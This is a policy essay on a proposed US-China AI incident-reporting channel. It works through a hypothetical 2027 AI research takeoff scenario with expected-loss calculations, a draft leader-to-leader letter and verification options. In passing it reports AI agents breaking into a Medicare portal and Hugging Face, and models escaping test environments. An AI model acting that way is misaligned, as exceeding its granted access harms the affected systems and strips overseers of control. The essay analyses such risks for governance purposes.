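The dialogue's leaders have been named, and the two sides have met at least once. On 21 November UDN reported that they had confirmed the next session for 27 November. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described that session as forthcoming.

Much less is public about the channel. In his November speech, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government had announced whether it would use text or voice, or whether the recipient would have to acknowledge a message. The channel had therefore probably not carried a real message by then. A later message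 could easily go unnoticed, because governments usually keep such exchanges secret and neither official text includes a promise to publish them.

The trade negotiators' role has some advantages. Bessent and He deal with each other regularly, and both can reach their presidents. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 Geneva talks as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The new dialogue's leaders are well matched, although neither is an expert on AI.

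But running a crisis line through trade negotiators is risky. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and they still disagree about advanced chips. A dispute over tariffs could halt the dialogue, as disputes over Taiwan halted military talks. Negotiators could also be tempted to offer quicker incident reports in return for looser chip controls. If He's office received a warning of a takeoff during such a negotiation, he would have good reason to suspect a bargaining move. The channel would be safer if the trade negotiators set it up and then handed it to an office with no part in the trade talks.

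### Four designs

Researchers have published several proposals for how such a channel might work. The four below differ in what would prompt a message, who would handle it and what it would contain.

| Proposal | What prompts a message | Who handles it | What the two sides share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | An AI incident, a major training run or the deployment of a new military AI system | An existing crisis line or a new one, for civilian and military AI | Warnings, and assurances that a system's behaviour was unintended |
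| Godek and Elmgren | Events that the two sides would define together | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups, including industry | Routine information on risks, incidents and domestic rules, with a joint review after an incident |
| Elmgren and Koh | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Civilian agencies | Technical facts about the incident |
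| Center for American Progress | An urgent safety concern, above all loss of control | An "AI red phone", alongside a regular working group | Safety concerns in real time, and each side's methods of testing and restricting models |

Ruhl, writing in 2024, considered the broadest range of uses. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that nobody ordered the drone's actions. In another, China notices that an AI system built in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers have minutes to act together. Neither government is responsible for the AI in the second example, so both can speak freely, which would not be the case in a takeoff inside an American company.

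Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' maritime agreement. The two sides would use it to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. This design is the slowest of the four to set up, but its regular exchanges would give each side a sense of what is normal for the other, making changes easier to notice.

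Karson Elmgren also wrote the provisional recommendations of July 2026, this time with Clarissa Koh, his colleague at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They want a voluntary and much narrower channel, which users could not use to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about policy. They prefer civilian hosts because China tends to cut off military contacts first in a political dispute. In one option, the State Department would lead on the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI, or the regulator could take the lead.

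They like the regulator because it could pass a notice to technical staff without sending it up the political hierarchy first. That would help in a runaway cyberattack, since engineers could start blocking it while politicians were still being briefed. But notice of a takeoff would need to reach political leaders first, because engineers in Beijing could do nothing about it, and the notice would have failed if it stayed with them for a week. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction in VOA's report on the channel. She thinks communication about an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

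The Center for American Progress focuses on loss of control and wants the channel to be part of a larger effort to slow AI development when necessary. It proposes that the Americans open the talks with a technical briefing on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then take questions from the Chinese. In that attack, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform. The Center quotes Helen Toner of CSET, who believes Americans could greatly influence China by being honest about what they are seeing and how they are responding.

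The proposals are vaguer about confidentiality, which may determine whether anyone uses the channel. An honest incident report describes what a secret model can do and how it got past its safeguards, both of which would help a competitor or a hacker. Elmgren and Koh deal with this partly by restricting the content. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on aligning and controlling AI, even if only one does so at first, while American companies protect the rest of their technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A confidentiality rule like the one for voluntary messages between the nuclear risk reduction centres would solve part of this problem.

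The Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian differs most from the American designs on whether reporting should be compulsory, arguing that the mechanism must not remain a verbal promise. Beijing might like a binding duty because the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so the Americans would have had to do most of the reporting. Washington could accept such a duty more easily if it also covered ordinary security failures, which Chinese companies presumably suffer too.

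### Companies must report to their own governments

A government can only notify another about AI incidents it knows of. Triolo points out that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other.

A case in Australia shows how slow this first step can be. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew of the breach in August, but the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Australia is a close American ally and was itself the victim, so there is little reason to expect China would have heard sooner.

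The twelve weeks include two delays with different causes. At first, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and no reporting law can make a company disclose something it has not noticed. OpenAI then knew for some time before the Australian government did, and a law could shorten this second delay. OpenAI was also slow to detect what had happened in the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July. It says it did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, after Hugging Face had already made it public.

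In a takeoff, the company would probably notice before anyone else, because its researchers would be working faster. The delay would come from its reluctance to disclose this, since its speed would be a trade secret and officials might respond by restricting its models. If research were moving at twice the old pace, a twelve-week delay would conceal nearly six months of progress at the old rate.

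American rules would do little to prevent such a delay. When Ruhl proposed notices of major training runs in 2024, an executive order by President Biden required companies to tell the federal government about theirs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he ordered a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, but his administration has kept its contents secret, so outsiders cannot tell what companies have to report under it. The Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing system. The government has some leverage over developers, since it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for several weeks.

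California has gone further with a state law, in force since January 2026, that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A data breach that hurt nobody, like the one in Australia, might not count. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those summaries may be the closest thing in American law to a report on a takeoff, but the office that receives them has no role in foreign policy.

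China's rules require faster reporting but also cover the wrong events. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. These rules would often cover a rogue agent that damaged a network, but not a model that did research unusually well. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries but would start building the channel anyway, because domestic systems could take too long to mature.

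### A takeoff that goes to plan

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system malfunctions, is compromised or misused, or behaves unexpectedly. The event must also endanger life or property so seriously that it calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that develop slowly, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

A successful takeoff would meet almost no part of this definition. It would happen over weeks or months, so it would have no obvious date. The models would be doing what their developers asked, which rules out malfunction and misuse. Nobody would have been hurt, and the danger would come from what the company or its government could do later, which an emergency service cannot respond to.

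Widening the talks to cover the testing of new models before release, as Bessent expects, would not close the gap, because a company can use a model to speed up its research long before it sells the model. A rule about releases would not yet have applied to the models behind Anthropic's acceleration in 2026. The same problem applies to Gilad Abiri's similar proposal in Caixin, where he argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system.

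CCTV's distinction between a security threat and technological competition doesn't help either, because a takeoff is both. American officials would probably see an American takeoff as a sign that their companies were winning, and would no more report it to China than a new fighter aircraft. Chinese officials would see it as a threat to the state. The two sides can agree that a rogue agent in a hospital network is a problem, whichever country it came from, but probably not on how to view an event that makes one of them much stronger.

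One could reply that no real takeoff would go entirely to plan. Companies would be rushing to use powerful new models, and some of these would probably break out of their test environments, as OpenAI's did in July. China would then hear about the incidents and might work out what lay behind them.

That reply also reveals a danger to the channel. If Washington reported that an unreleased model had broken into a foreign network, Beijing would learn that the model existed and what it could do. A government that wanted to hide a takeoff would be tempted to withhold incident reports or remove the details that made them useful, which could weaken the channel when accidents were most likely.

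### Triggers that could cover a takeoff

Ruhl's proposed notice of major training runs is the simplest addition. It would reveal a takeoff that depended on much more computing power, but not an acceleration like Anthropic's.

The governments could instead set a threshold for the pace of research, as Anthropic's own policy does. But pace is hard to measure, and METR's plausible range for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the trigger had been a doubling, officials could have argued either way about whether Anthropic had reached it. With a trigger of 1.3 they would have sent a notice that might have been a false alarm, and with a trigger of 3 they would almost certainly have sent nothing. The governments could avoid some of this argument by agreeing to notify each other within, say, ten days of receiving an outside evaluator's report that a company had probably crossed the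 threshold. Officials would not have to decide whether the evaluator was right, but they might be tempted to prevent anyone from commissioning such a report.

Another possible threshold is autonomy. On Anthropic's scale, it would be crossed the first time AI did a substantial share of the company's research without human supervision. This is closer to the definition of a takeoff than any measure of speed. But the company would assess itself, and it could stay below the threshold by keeping a person nominally in charge.

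A government's own decisions are easier to date. A rule could require each government to notify the other whenever it orders a company to stop or delay work on a model for security reasons, as Washington did with Mythos and Fable. No company could dispute that such an order existed. But the rule would apply only after a government had decided to intervene, and a government that welcomed a takeoff might not issue an order.

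The Center for American Progress comes closest to addressing the problem. It wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" as one that would require them to slow AI development, starting with a narrow definition and expanding it over time. A takeoff could fit that definition even if nothing had gone wrong. But a country that declared such a threat would be admitting that its own companies should slow down, so the leading country would be reluctant to declare one.

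Regular reports would not need a trigger. If each government sent the other a monthly estimate of the pace of AI research, a takeoff would show up in the figures without anyone having to declare it. The routine exchanges proposed by Godek and Elmgren could include such an estimate. The first few reports would be easy, because companies already publish much of the relevant information. Once the figures began to rise quickly, the leading government would face a harder choice between continuing to report them and stopping. Stopping would itself warn the rival, which is useful if the purpose is to inform it, but a leader that did not want to do so would have a reason never to begin reporting.

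For these reasons, a clause allowing voluntary messages on any subject may be the most realistic addition for now. It would not oblige anyone to reveal a takeoff, but an official who wanted to disclose one would not first have to argue that an American company's breakthrough counted as an "incident".

### The sceptics and the replies

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. In remarks reported by VOA, he argues that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. His argument applies especially to a takeoff, because China has little reason to accept limits while it thinks it can win, and the United States has little reason to share news of its progress while it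 thinks it is winning.

McGuire still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Other experts quoted in the same report would also count a modest result as success. Sam Bresnick of CSET calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks the "low-hanging fruit". Sisson expects no major breakthrough but thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

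Another objection is that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, or might stop answering whenever it was angry. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it, and they see signs that Chinese leaders increasingly believe this. Xi has called for systems of risk warning and emergency response, and recently mentioned "technological loss of control" as a particular concern. The Center for American Progress adds that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to take part, since an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule, and that the party probably worries more about a reckless American company than a reckless Chinese one.

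These replies are persuasive about accidents, which frighten both governments, but weaker about a takeoff, because the two would not share the same fear. China would badly want the news, and the United States would have to decide whether to share it without getting anything in return. Washington might then be the one demanding concessions.

Sceptics can also point to Trump, who rejected joint governance of AI in September and promised joint guardrails in November. A US official who sent a frank warning over the channel could not be sure the president would stand by it a week later, and the Chinese recipient would know that. A written procedure approved in advance by both leaders would reduce this problem, though a president could still disown it.

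The best reason to build the channel anyway is that credibility takes time to earn. If American incident reports proved accurate over a year or two, including those that embarrassed American companies, Chinese officials would have some grounds for believing a message about a takeoff. They could check very little of a claim about research inside a private company, unlike a report of a break-in, which they could compare with their own network logs. But if China discovered that the Americans had reported every small accident and left out the takeoff, it would probably conclude that the omission was deliberate.

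## A worked scenario: whom to tell, what to say and when

Suppose that in February 2027 the White House learns that AI systems do most of the research at an American AI company. The company is about six months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor. It is ready to train a stronger model but doubts that it could control that model. The public doesn't know any of this and, as far as American officials can tell, neither does the Chinese government.

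The scenario, probabilities and losses below are hypothetical. They help to show which beliefs a president's decision depends on, but not what that decision should be.

A six-month lead could become a large one if AI speeds up research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI does all of the research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appears. Six months at that speed would bring as much progress as five years do now. People still do some of the research in this scenario, so the speed-up would be smaller at first, but both governments would have reason to expect the gap to widen.

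### Silence or disclosure

Suppose a Chinese attack on the American project would do 100 units of harm and a reckless Chinese race would do 20. If the White House says nothing and China never finds out, the harm is zero. If China does find out, we assume a 10% chance that it attacks and a 50% chance that it races, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If q is the chance that China finds out, the expected harm from silence is 20q.

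Suppose the White House discloses the takeoff and proposes limits on both countries. China is then certain to know about the takeoff, so the chance of a race rises to 70%. The chance of an attack falls to 4%, because China hears the news early, with an explanation and an offer. There is a 20% chance that China accepts the limits, which are worth 40. They are worth more than avoiding a race because they would also make the American company less likely to lose control of its next model. The expected net harm from disclosure is therefore 4 + 14 − 8 = 10.

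On these figures, disclosure is better if q is above 0.5. If there is no hope of joint limits, the loss from disclosure is 18, and disclosure is better only if q is above 0.9.

It may be easier to estimate the chance of discovery month by month. An 11% chance each month adds up to about 50% over six months, and reaching 90% would require about 32% a month. Twelve people who each had a 1% chance per month of giving the secret away would produce the 11%, and many more than twelve would know what was happening at the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that lax security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American AI companies. Security may have improved since then. China's leaders would also have to believe what their spies told them, which could take longer than stealing the secret.

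### Changing the assumptions

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Disclosure is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20q | 10 | 0.50 |
| No chance of joint limits | 20q | 18 | 0.90 |
| 10% chance of attack after disclosure | 20q | 16 | 0.80 |
| 14% chance of attack after disclosure | 20q | 20 | Never |
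| 20% chance of attack after discovery | 30q | 10 | 0.33 |
| 4% chance of attack after discovery | 14q | 10 | 0.71 |
| An attack costs 1,000 | 110q | 46 | 0.42 |
| 10% chance of joint limits after discovery | 16q | 10 | 0.63 |

The case for disclosure depends heavily on the belief that China is less likely to attack if Washington tells it than if it finds out on its own. If the chance of attack is 10% either way and China will not accept limits, disclosure carries a loss of 24 and silence is always better. The severity of an attack matters less. Raising the loss from an attack to 1,000 makes both options much worse but lowers the threshold only to 0.42. No matter how large that loss is, the threshold never falls below 0.4, the ratio of the two chances of attack.

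These chances are for an attack serious enough to cause a loss of 100, such as a missile strike. Sabotage is much more likely, and presumably accounts for most of Delaney's 60% estimate that China would act effectively if it expected to be disempowered. Suppose sabotage causes a loss of 10 and is 60% likely whether China discovers the takeoff or hears about it from Washington. That adds 6 to the expected loss in each case and raises the threshold to about 0.62.

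Some officials would also object to counting an undiscovered takeoff as zero. If they valued a secret American lead at 5, they would prefer disclosure only if q were above 0.6. Others might count the lead as a cost, because a company that doubts it can control its next model would be going ahead without outside help.

Nobody knows the two chances of attack, and no past case is similar enough to estimate them from. The chance of joint limits is almost as uncertain, though American diplomats could get some idea of it by sounding out Chinese diplomats in advance. Counterintelligence officers could roughly estimate q. How bad each outcome would be is partly a value judgement, and Beijing would judge differently. A president can influence some of these numbers, since better security lowers q and a well-written message should make an attack less likely.

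### Choosing a channel

The White House could use any of six channels, or several together.

| Channel | Speed | Authority | Secrecy | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader to leader | Hours, if Xi responds | Highest | Good | Strong on intentions, weak on technical facts |
| National security advisers | A day or two | High | Good | Strong if they can answer questions |
| Military line | Hours to days | Limited to the armed forces | Good | Strong on troop movements, weak on AI |
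| Incident channel | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Untested, and linked to trade talks |
| Scientists' contacts | Days or weeks | None | Poor | Strong on technical facts |
| Public statement | Minutes | High | None | Hard to retract, but may look like a boast |

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and relied heavily on their personal rapport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Xi would probably read a letter from Trump himself. But he might not trust it, because Trump's administration had tightened the chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting. The rapport would also be of little use to Trump's successor. The two leaders usually meet months apart, so waiting for their next meeting could use up much of a six-month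 lead.

National security advisers can talk for hours, which a letter does not allow. Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met privately in Vienna, Malta, Bangkok and Beijing during the Biden administration. Advisers can test an idea without committing their leaders to it, and each can bring one or two technical experts. They are a poor first channel only because a Chinese adviser would have to consult Xi before saying anything.

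The military line would be most useful for a narrow assurance. American officers could tell their Chinese counterparts, in the same hour the letter arrived, that US forces were not on alert. They should not have to explain the takeoff, because a Chinese general who first heard about it from the Pentagon might assume the Pentagon was running it.

The incident channel may not be working by February. If it is, the White House could use it for weekly updates, which technical staff would understand better than Xi's office would.

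Scientists could help China judge whether the claim was plausible. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, have both taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings that began in 2023. But researchers cannot speak for governments, many of them work with companies competing to build advanced AI, and they would not keep a secret for long. They should talk only after the leaders have spoken, and only about what is already in the message.

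A public statement would be the fastest option and the hardest to take back. It would also put Xi under pressure to respond in public, as Gilpatric's speech did to Khrushchev. And it might not stand out. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. A congresswoman shared it and called for an urgent pause. The White House might face a domestic argument about a pause before China had replied.

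The best combination is probably a letter from Trump to Xi, with a military assurance in the same hour and a meeting of advisers within two days. The letter gives the message authority, and Xi can show it to his colleagues. The meeting lets Xi's experts ask questions. The White House should also have a public statement ready, but use it only if the news leaks.

### What the message should say

The letter should be short enough for Xi to read himself and specific enough for his experts to question. It needs five elements, and a draft might run as follows:

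1. **What was found.** AI systems at an American company now do most of its research. American officials and an outside evaluator confirmed this last week.
2. **What is uncertain.** The speed-up may fade. The company does not know whether it could control its next model.
3. **What is being held back.** The company will not train that model for 60 days. No part of the US armed forces is using the current one.
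4. **What is proposed.** China's leading developers hold back their own next models for the same period. Neither country attacks the other's AI projects. Experts from both sides meet within a week to discuss a longer agreement.
5. **What evidence is offered.** An evaluator acceptable to both governments will answer an agreed list of questions. The next letter will follow in seven days, whatever has happened.

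The letter should not name the company or say where its computers are, because either detail would help an attacker. It also should not estimate the American lead. China can make its own estimate, and it would read any figure from Washington as either a threat or an invitation to catch up. Every statement in the letter has to be true, so officials would need to check the one about the armed forces before sending it.

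Holding back the next model is the part of the proposal most likely to convince China, because the United States would risk part of its lead. If Chinese developers ignored the proposal and kept going, a 60-day hold would cut a six-month lead to about four months. The White House could limit that loss by extending the hold only if China matched it.

The letter would also have to explain an apparent change of policy, since Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American companies had to keep their lead. The company's doubts about control would explain the change. Delaney notes that Washington could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries, to avoid appearing to give in to a threat. The letter could also repeat Xi's words in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control.

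The promise not to attack comes from Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which proposes that both countries formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks promises would provide a basis for further measures. In this scenario Washington would give up little by making the promise, since it is ahead and has no reason to bomb China. China would give up more, and might ask for something in return.

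That is why the first letter should propose only a short hold. Others have proposed larger deals. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want both governments to back a single laboratory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. For any such plan, the two governments would have to agree on who gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

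A sixty-day arrangement would only postpone that argument. When it expired, the United States would still be ahead, and China would have to decide whether to extend terms that kept it behind.

### Evidence that gives little away

To prove that it is holding back, a company has to show what its computers are doing, but its records of this contain its most valuable secrets. Training logs may reveal a model's size, data and training method. A list of the data centres the company has shut down would show an attacker where the chips are. Some checks reveal much less than these records would.

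Busy chips use several times as much power as idle ones. If the company moved its research to one building and then shut that building down, an electricity meter could confirm that it stayed shut without revealing what the chips had been doing. But a meter cannot distinguish research from serving customers, so it would provide little information about buildings still in use. China would also need some idea of how many chips the company had elsewhere.

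An outside evaluator could look at everything but answer only yes or no to an agreed list of questions, such as whether the company had started a new training run above a certain size. The evaluator would be an obvious target for spies, and Beijing might not trust an American one, so the two governments might have to choose someone from a third country.

Chinese scientists could send difficult, unpublished problems, and the American model could return short answers within hours. The answers should be short because Chinese developers could train their own models on long ones. The exchange would be good evidence of the model's ability and would reveal almost nothing about how the company had built it, but it would not be evidence of restraint.

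The company could put its internal records in a file and calculate a short code from it, called a cryptographic hash, which would change if even one letter of the file changed. Washington would send China only the code now. If it released the file a year later, China could recalculate the code to check that nobody had rewritten the file since. This would not prove that the original records were accurate, but it would make it harder to invent a convenient history afterwards.

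The White House could arrange any of these within days or weeks. They are enough for a 60-day hold but probably not for a long agreement. The most detailed plan for a long agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, and the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Even then, a country with ten million AI chips could have 150,000 untracked. In this scenario the takeoff has already begun and the lead is six months, so the technology would come too late unless someone had started developing it earlier.

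Delaney recommends investing in verification research whichever strategy a government prefers, since it keeps the option of an agreement open. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests building some of the controls into the chips themselves. Chan and colleagues say governments should work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs. A company could then stop training its next model while still serving its customers, which would make a pause cheaper and therefore easier to promise.

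### When to send it

People who want to act before a takeoff argue that there would not be enough time to build an agreement during one. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it by ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks none of the default paths through superintelligence is safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, under which neither country would have to worry that the other was cutting corners.

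An early agreement is also easier to make fair, because neither side yet knows that it will lose. But officials may not take the danger seriously enough to give anything up. Time may also be short. In its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, the AI Futures Project predicts that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027.

Before then, the two countries could take the more modest step of agreeing on norms for reporting early warning signs, as Chan and colleagues recommend. That would make the February letter less of a shock. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends writing response plans in advance for discoveries of unacceptable risk, threats of military action and stolen model weights. A government with those plans could send its message in days.

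Aschenbrenner takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the United States should offer China a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. China would then have to negotiate, because it would know that it could not win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

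He thinks an earlier treaty would be too unstable. In the 1980s the superpowers could reduce their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained them little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain everything by breaking the treaty. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up, though that is compatible with talking to China earlier.

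Aschenbrenner's argument about cheating is serious, and it is why any agreement would need good verification. But his timing fits this scenario badly. He wants a lead of about two years and thinks that making the technology safe might require a six-month delay in the middle of the takeoff. Here, that delay would use up the whole lead. Just as an American victory became clear, China would also have the most reason to attack and the least reason to believe a promise of non-interference. He recognises the danger of an attack and hopes the offer would prevent it. *Panda vs. Eagle* adds that if racing has some chance of killing everyone, cooperation may serve the American interest better.

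The remaining option is to disclose soon after discovery, though the White House might want to wait a month to check the evidence and improve the letter. On the original figures, China has an 11% chance of finding out during that month, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.11 × 20 + 0.89 × 10 = 11.1, compared with 10 for disclosing at once. The delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of joint limits from 20% to a little over 23%, or improved the odds in some other way. A few days spent confirming the facts would easily be worth it, but a month of argument between government departments probably would not.

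### If China is ahead

Suppose that a Chinese company has the six-month lead and Beijing is deciding whether to tell Washington. The United States has conventional weapons that can reach Chinese data centres, and it has more chips to race with. Suppose also that the chance of an American attack is 15% after discovery and 10% after a warning, and that the chance of a reckless race is 80% and 90% respectively. The expected loss from silence is 31q. With the same chance of joint limits as before, the expected loss from disclosure is 10 + 18 − 8 = 20, so disclosure is better only if q is above about 0.65. Beijing would have more reason to keep quiet than Washington does in the original scenario.

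An exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation, gives some idea of how Washington might react. In the game, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players acting as senior American officials first learn that China's Communist Party has started a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

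RAND ran that exercise only six times, and Girven describes the games in the series as two-hour sessions, so they are weak evidence of what real officials would do in a crisis. But they suggest that Beijing would do better to open with the loss-of-control problem than with its own progress. A Chinese letter that began with test results would help the Americans who wanted to race make their case.

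Beijing would have one practical advantage in that it could prepare the message in private and choose when to send it, as it did before its 2024 missile test. But it would have to assume that the letter might soon appear in the American press. American officials would doubt China's promises at least as much as Chinese officials would doubt America's. Aschenbrenner fears that China's leaders would use superintelligence to make their rule permanent and impose their will abroad, and many in Washington would share that fear.

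American officials could test their draft letter by imagining that China had the lead and Xi had sent the letter to Trump. They should not expect Xi to believe anything in it that they would not believe from him. A bare promise not to exploit the lead would probably fail this test, but a pause in training that Chinese experts could partly check might pass.

### If the alarm is false

The company could be mistaken, or exaggerating to attract investors or government support. The players in RAND's exercise had to judge such a claim and wanted the government to be able to assess it quickly. Officials could ask an outside evaluator to give the AI new research problems and check whether the apparent progress came simply from using more chips.

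A real speed-up might also fade. Chan and colleagues explain that new ideas get harder to find, but better AI adds more researchers to look for them. They call the balance between these two effects r. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests acceleration, but the data are limited. A shortage of chips for experiments could also stop the speed-up, and so could the length of training runs, which can take three months or more.

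To include this in the sums, suppose that if Washington reports a false alarm, the loss is 5, because China speeds up for no reason and is less likely to believe the next warning. Staying silent about a false alarm causes no loss. When officials are 80% sure that the takeoff is real, disclosure has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 and silence has an expected loss of 16q, so disclosure is better if q is above about 0.56. When they are only 50% sure, q has to be above 0.75. When they are less than one-third sure, silence is better even if discovery is certain.

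Those figures are for a full disclosure with a proposal. A routine report that research at one company had sped up, and that officials were checking why, would do much less harm if it proved wrong. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with no single threshold. If he is right, a series of modest reports would describe events more accurately than one dramatic announcement and would be easier to correct.

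If the White House had already sent the letter when the alarm proved false, it should immediately tell Beijing that the alarm was false, explain the mistake and release China from the hold. Beijing might suspect that the Americans had invented the takeoff to slow China down. The best evidence against that would be that the American company had stopped work too.

### If the news leaks

The more people the White House consults, the more likely a leak becomes, so it should have a letter ready before it consults widely. If a newspaper called for comment, the White House could send the letter to Beijing before the story was published. Even an hour's notice would show that Washington had meant to tell China. The White House should not deny a true story to gain time, because it would soon need Beijing to believe its account of the same events.

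A leak after the letter arrived would make it harder for Xi to accept a hold that he might have accepted in private, because the public would know that China was behind and that the idea was American. The letter could reduce this risk by proposing that neither side publish it and by suggesting what both would say if it leaked. The simplest joint statement would be that the two governments were discussing the safety of a new AI system, which would be true and would not make either look weak.

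Other governments would read the story too. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading AI project, because it has no prospect of catching up. The White House should therefore have a version of its assurances ready to send to Moscow on the day of the leak.
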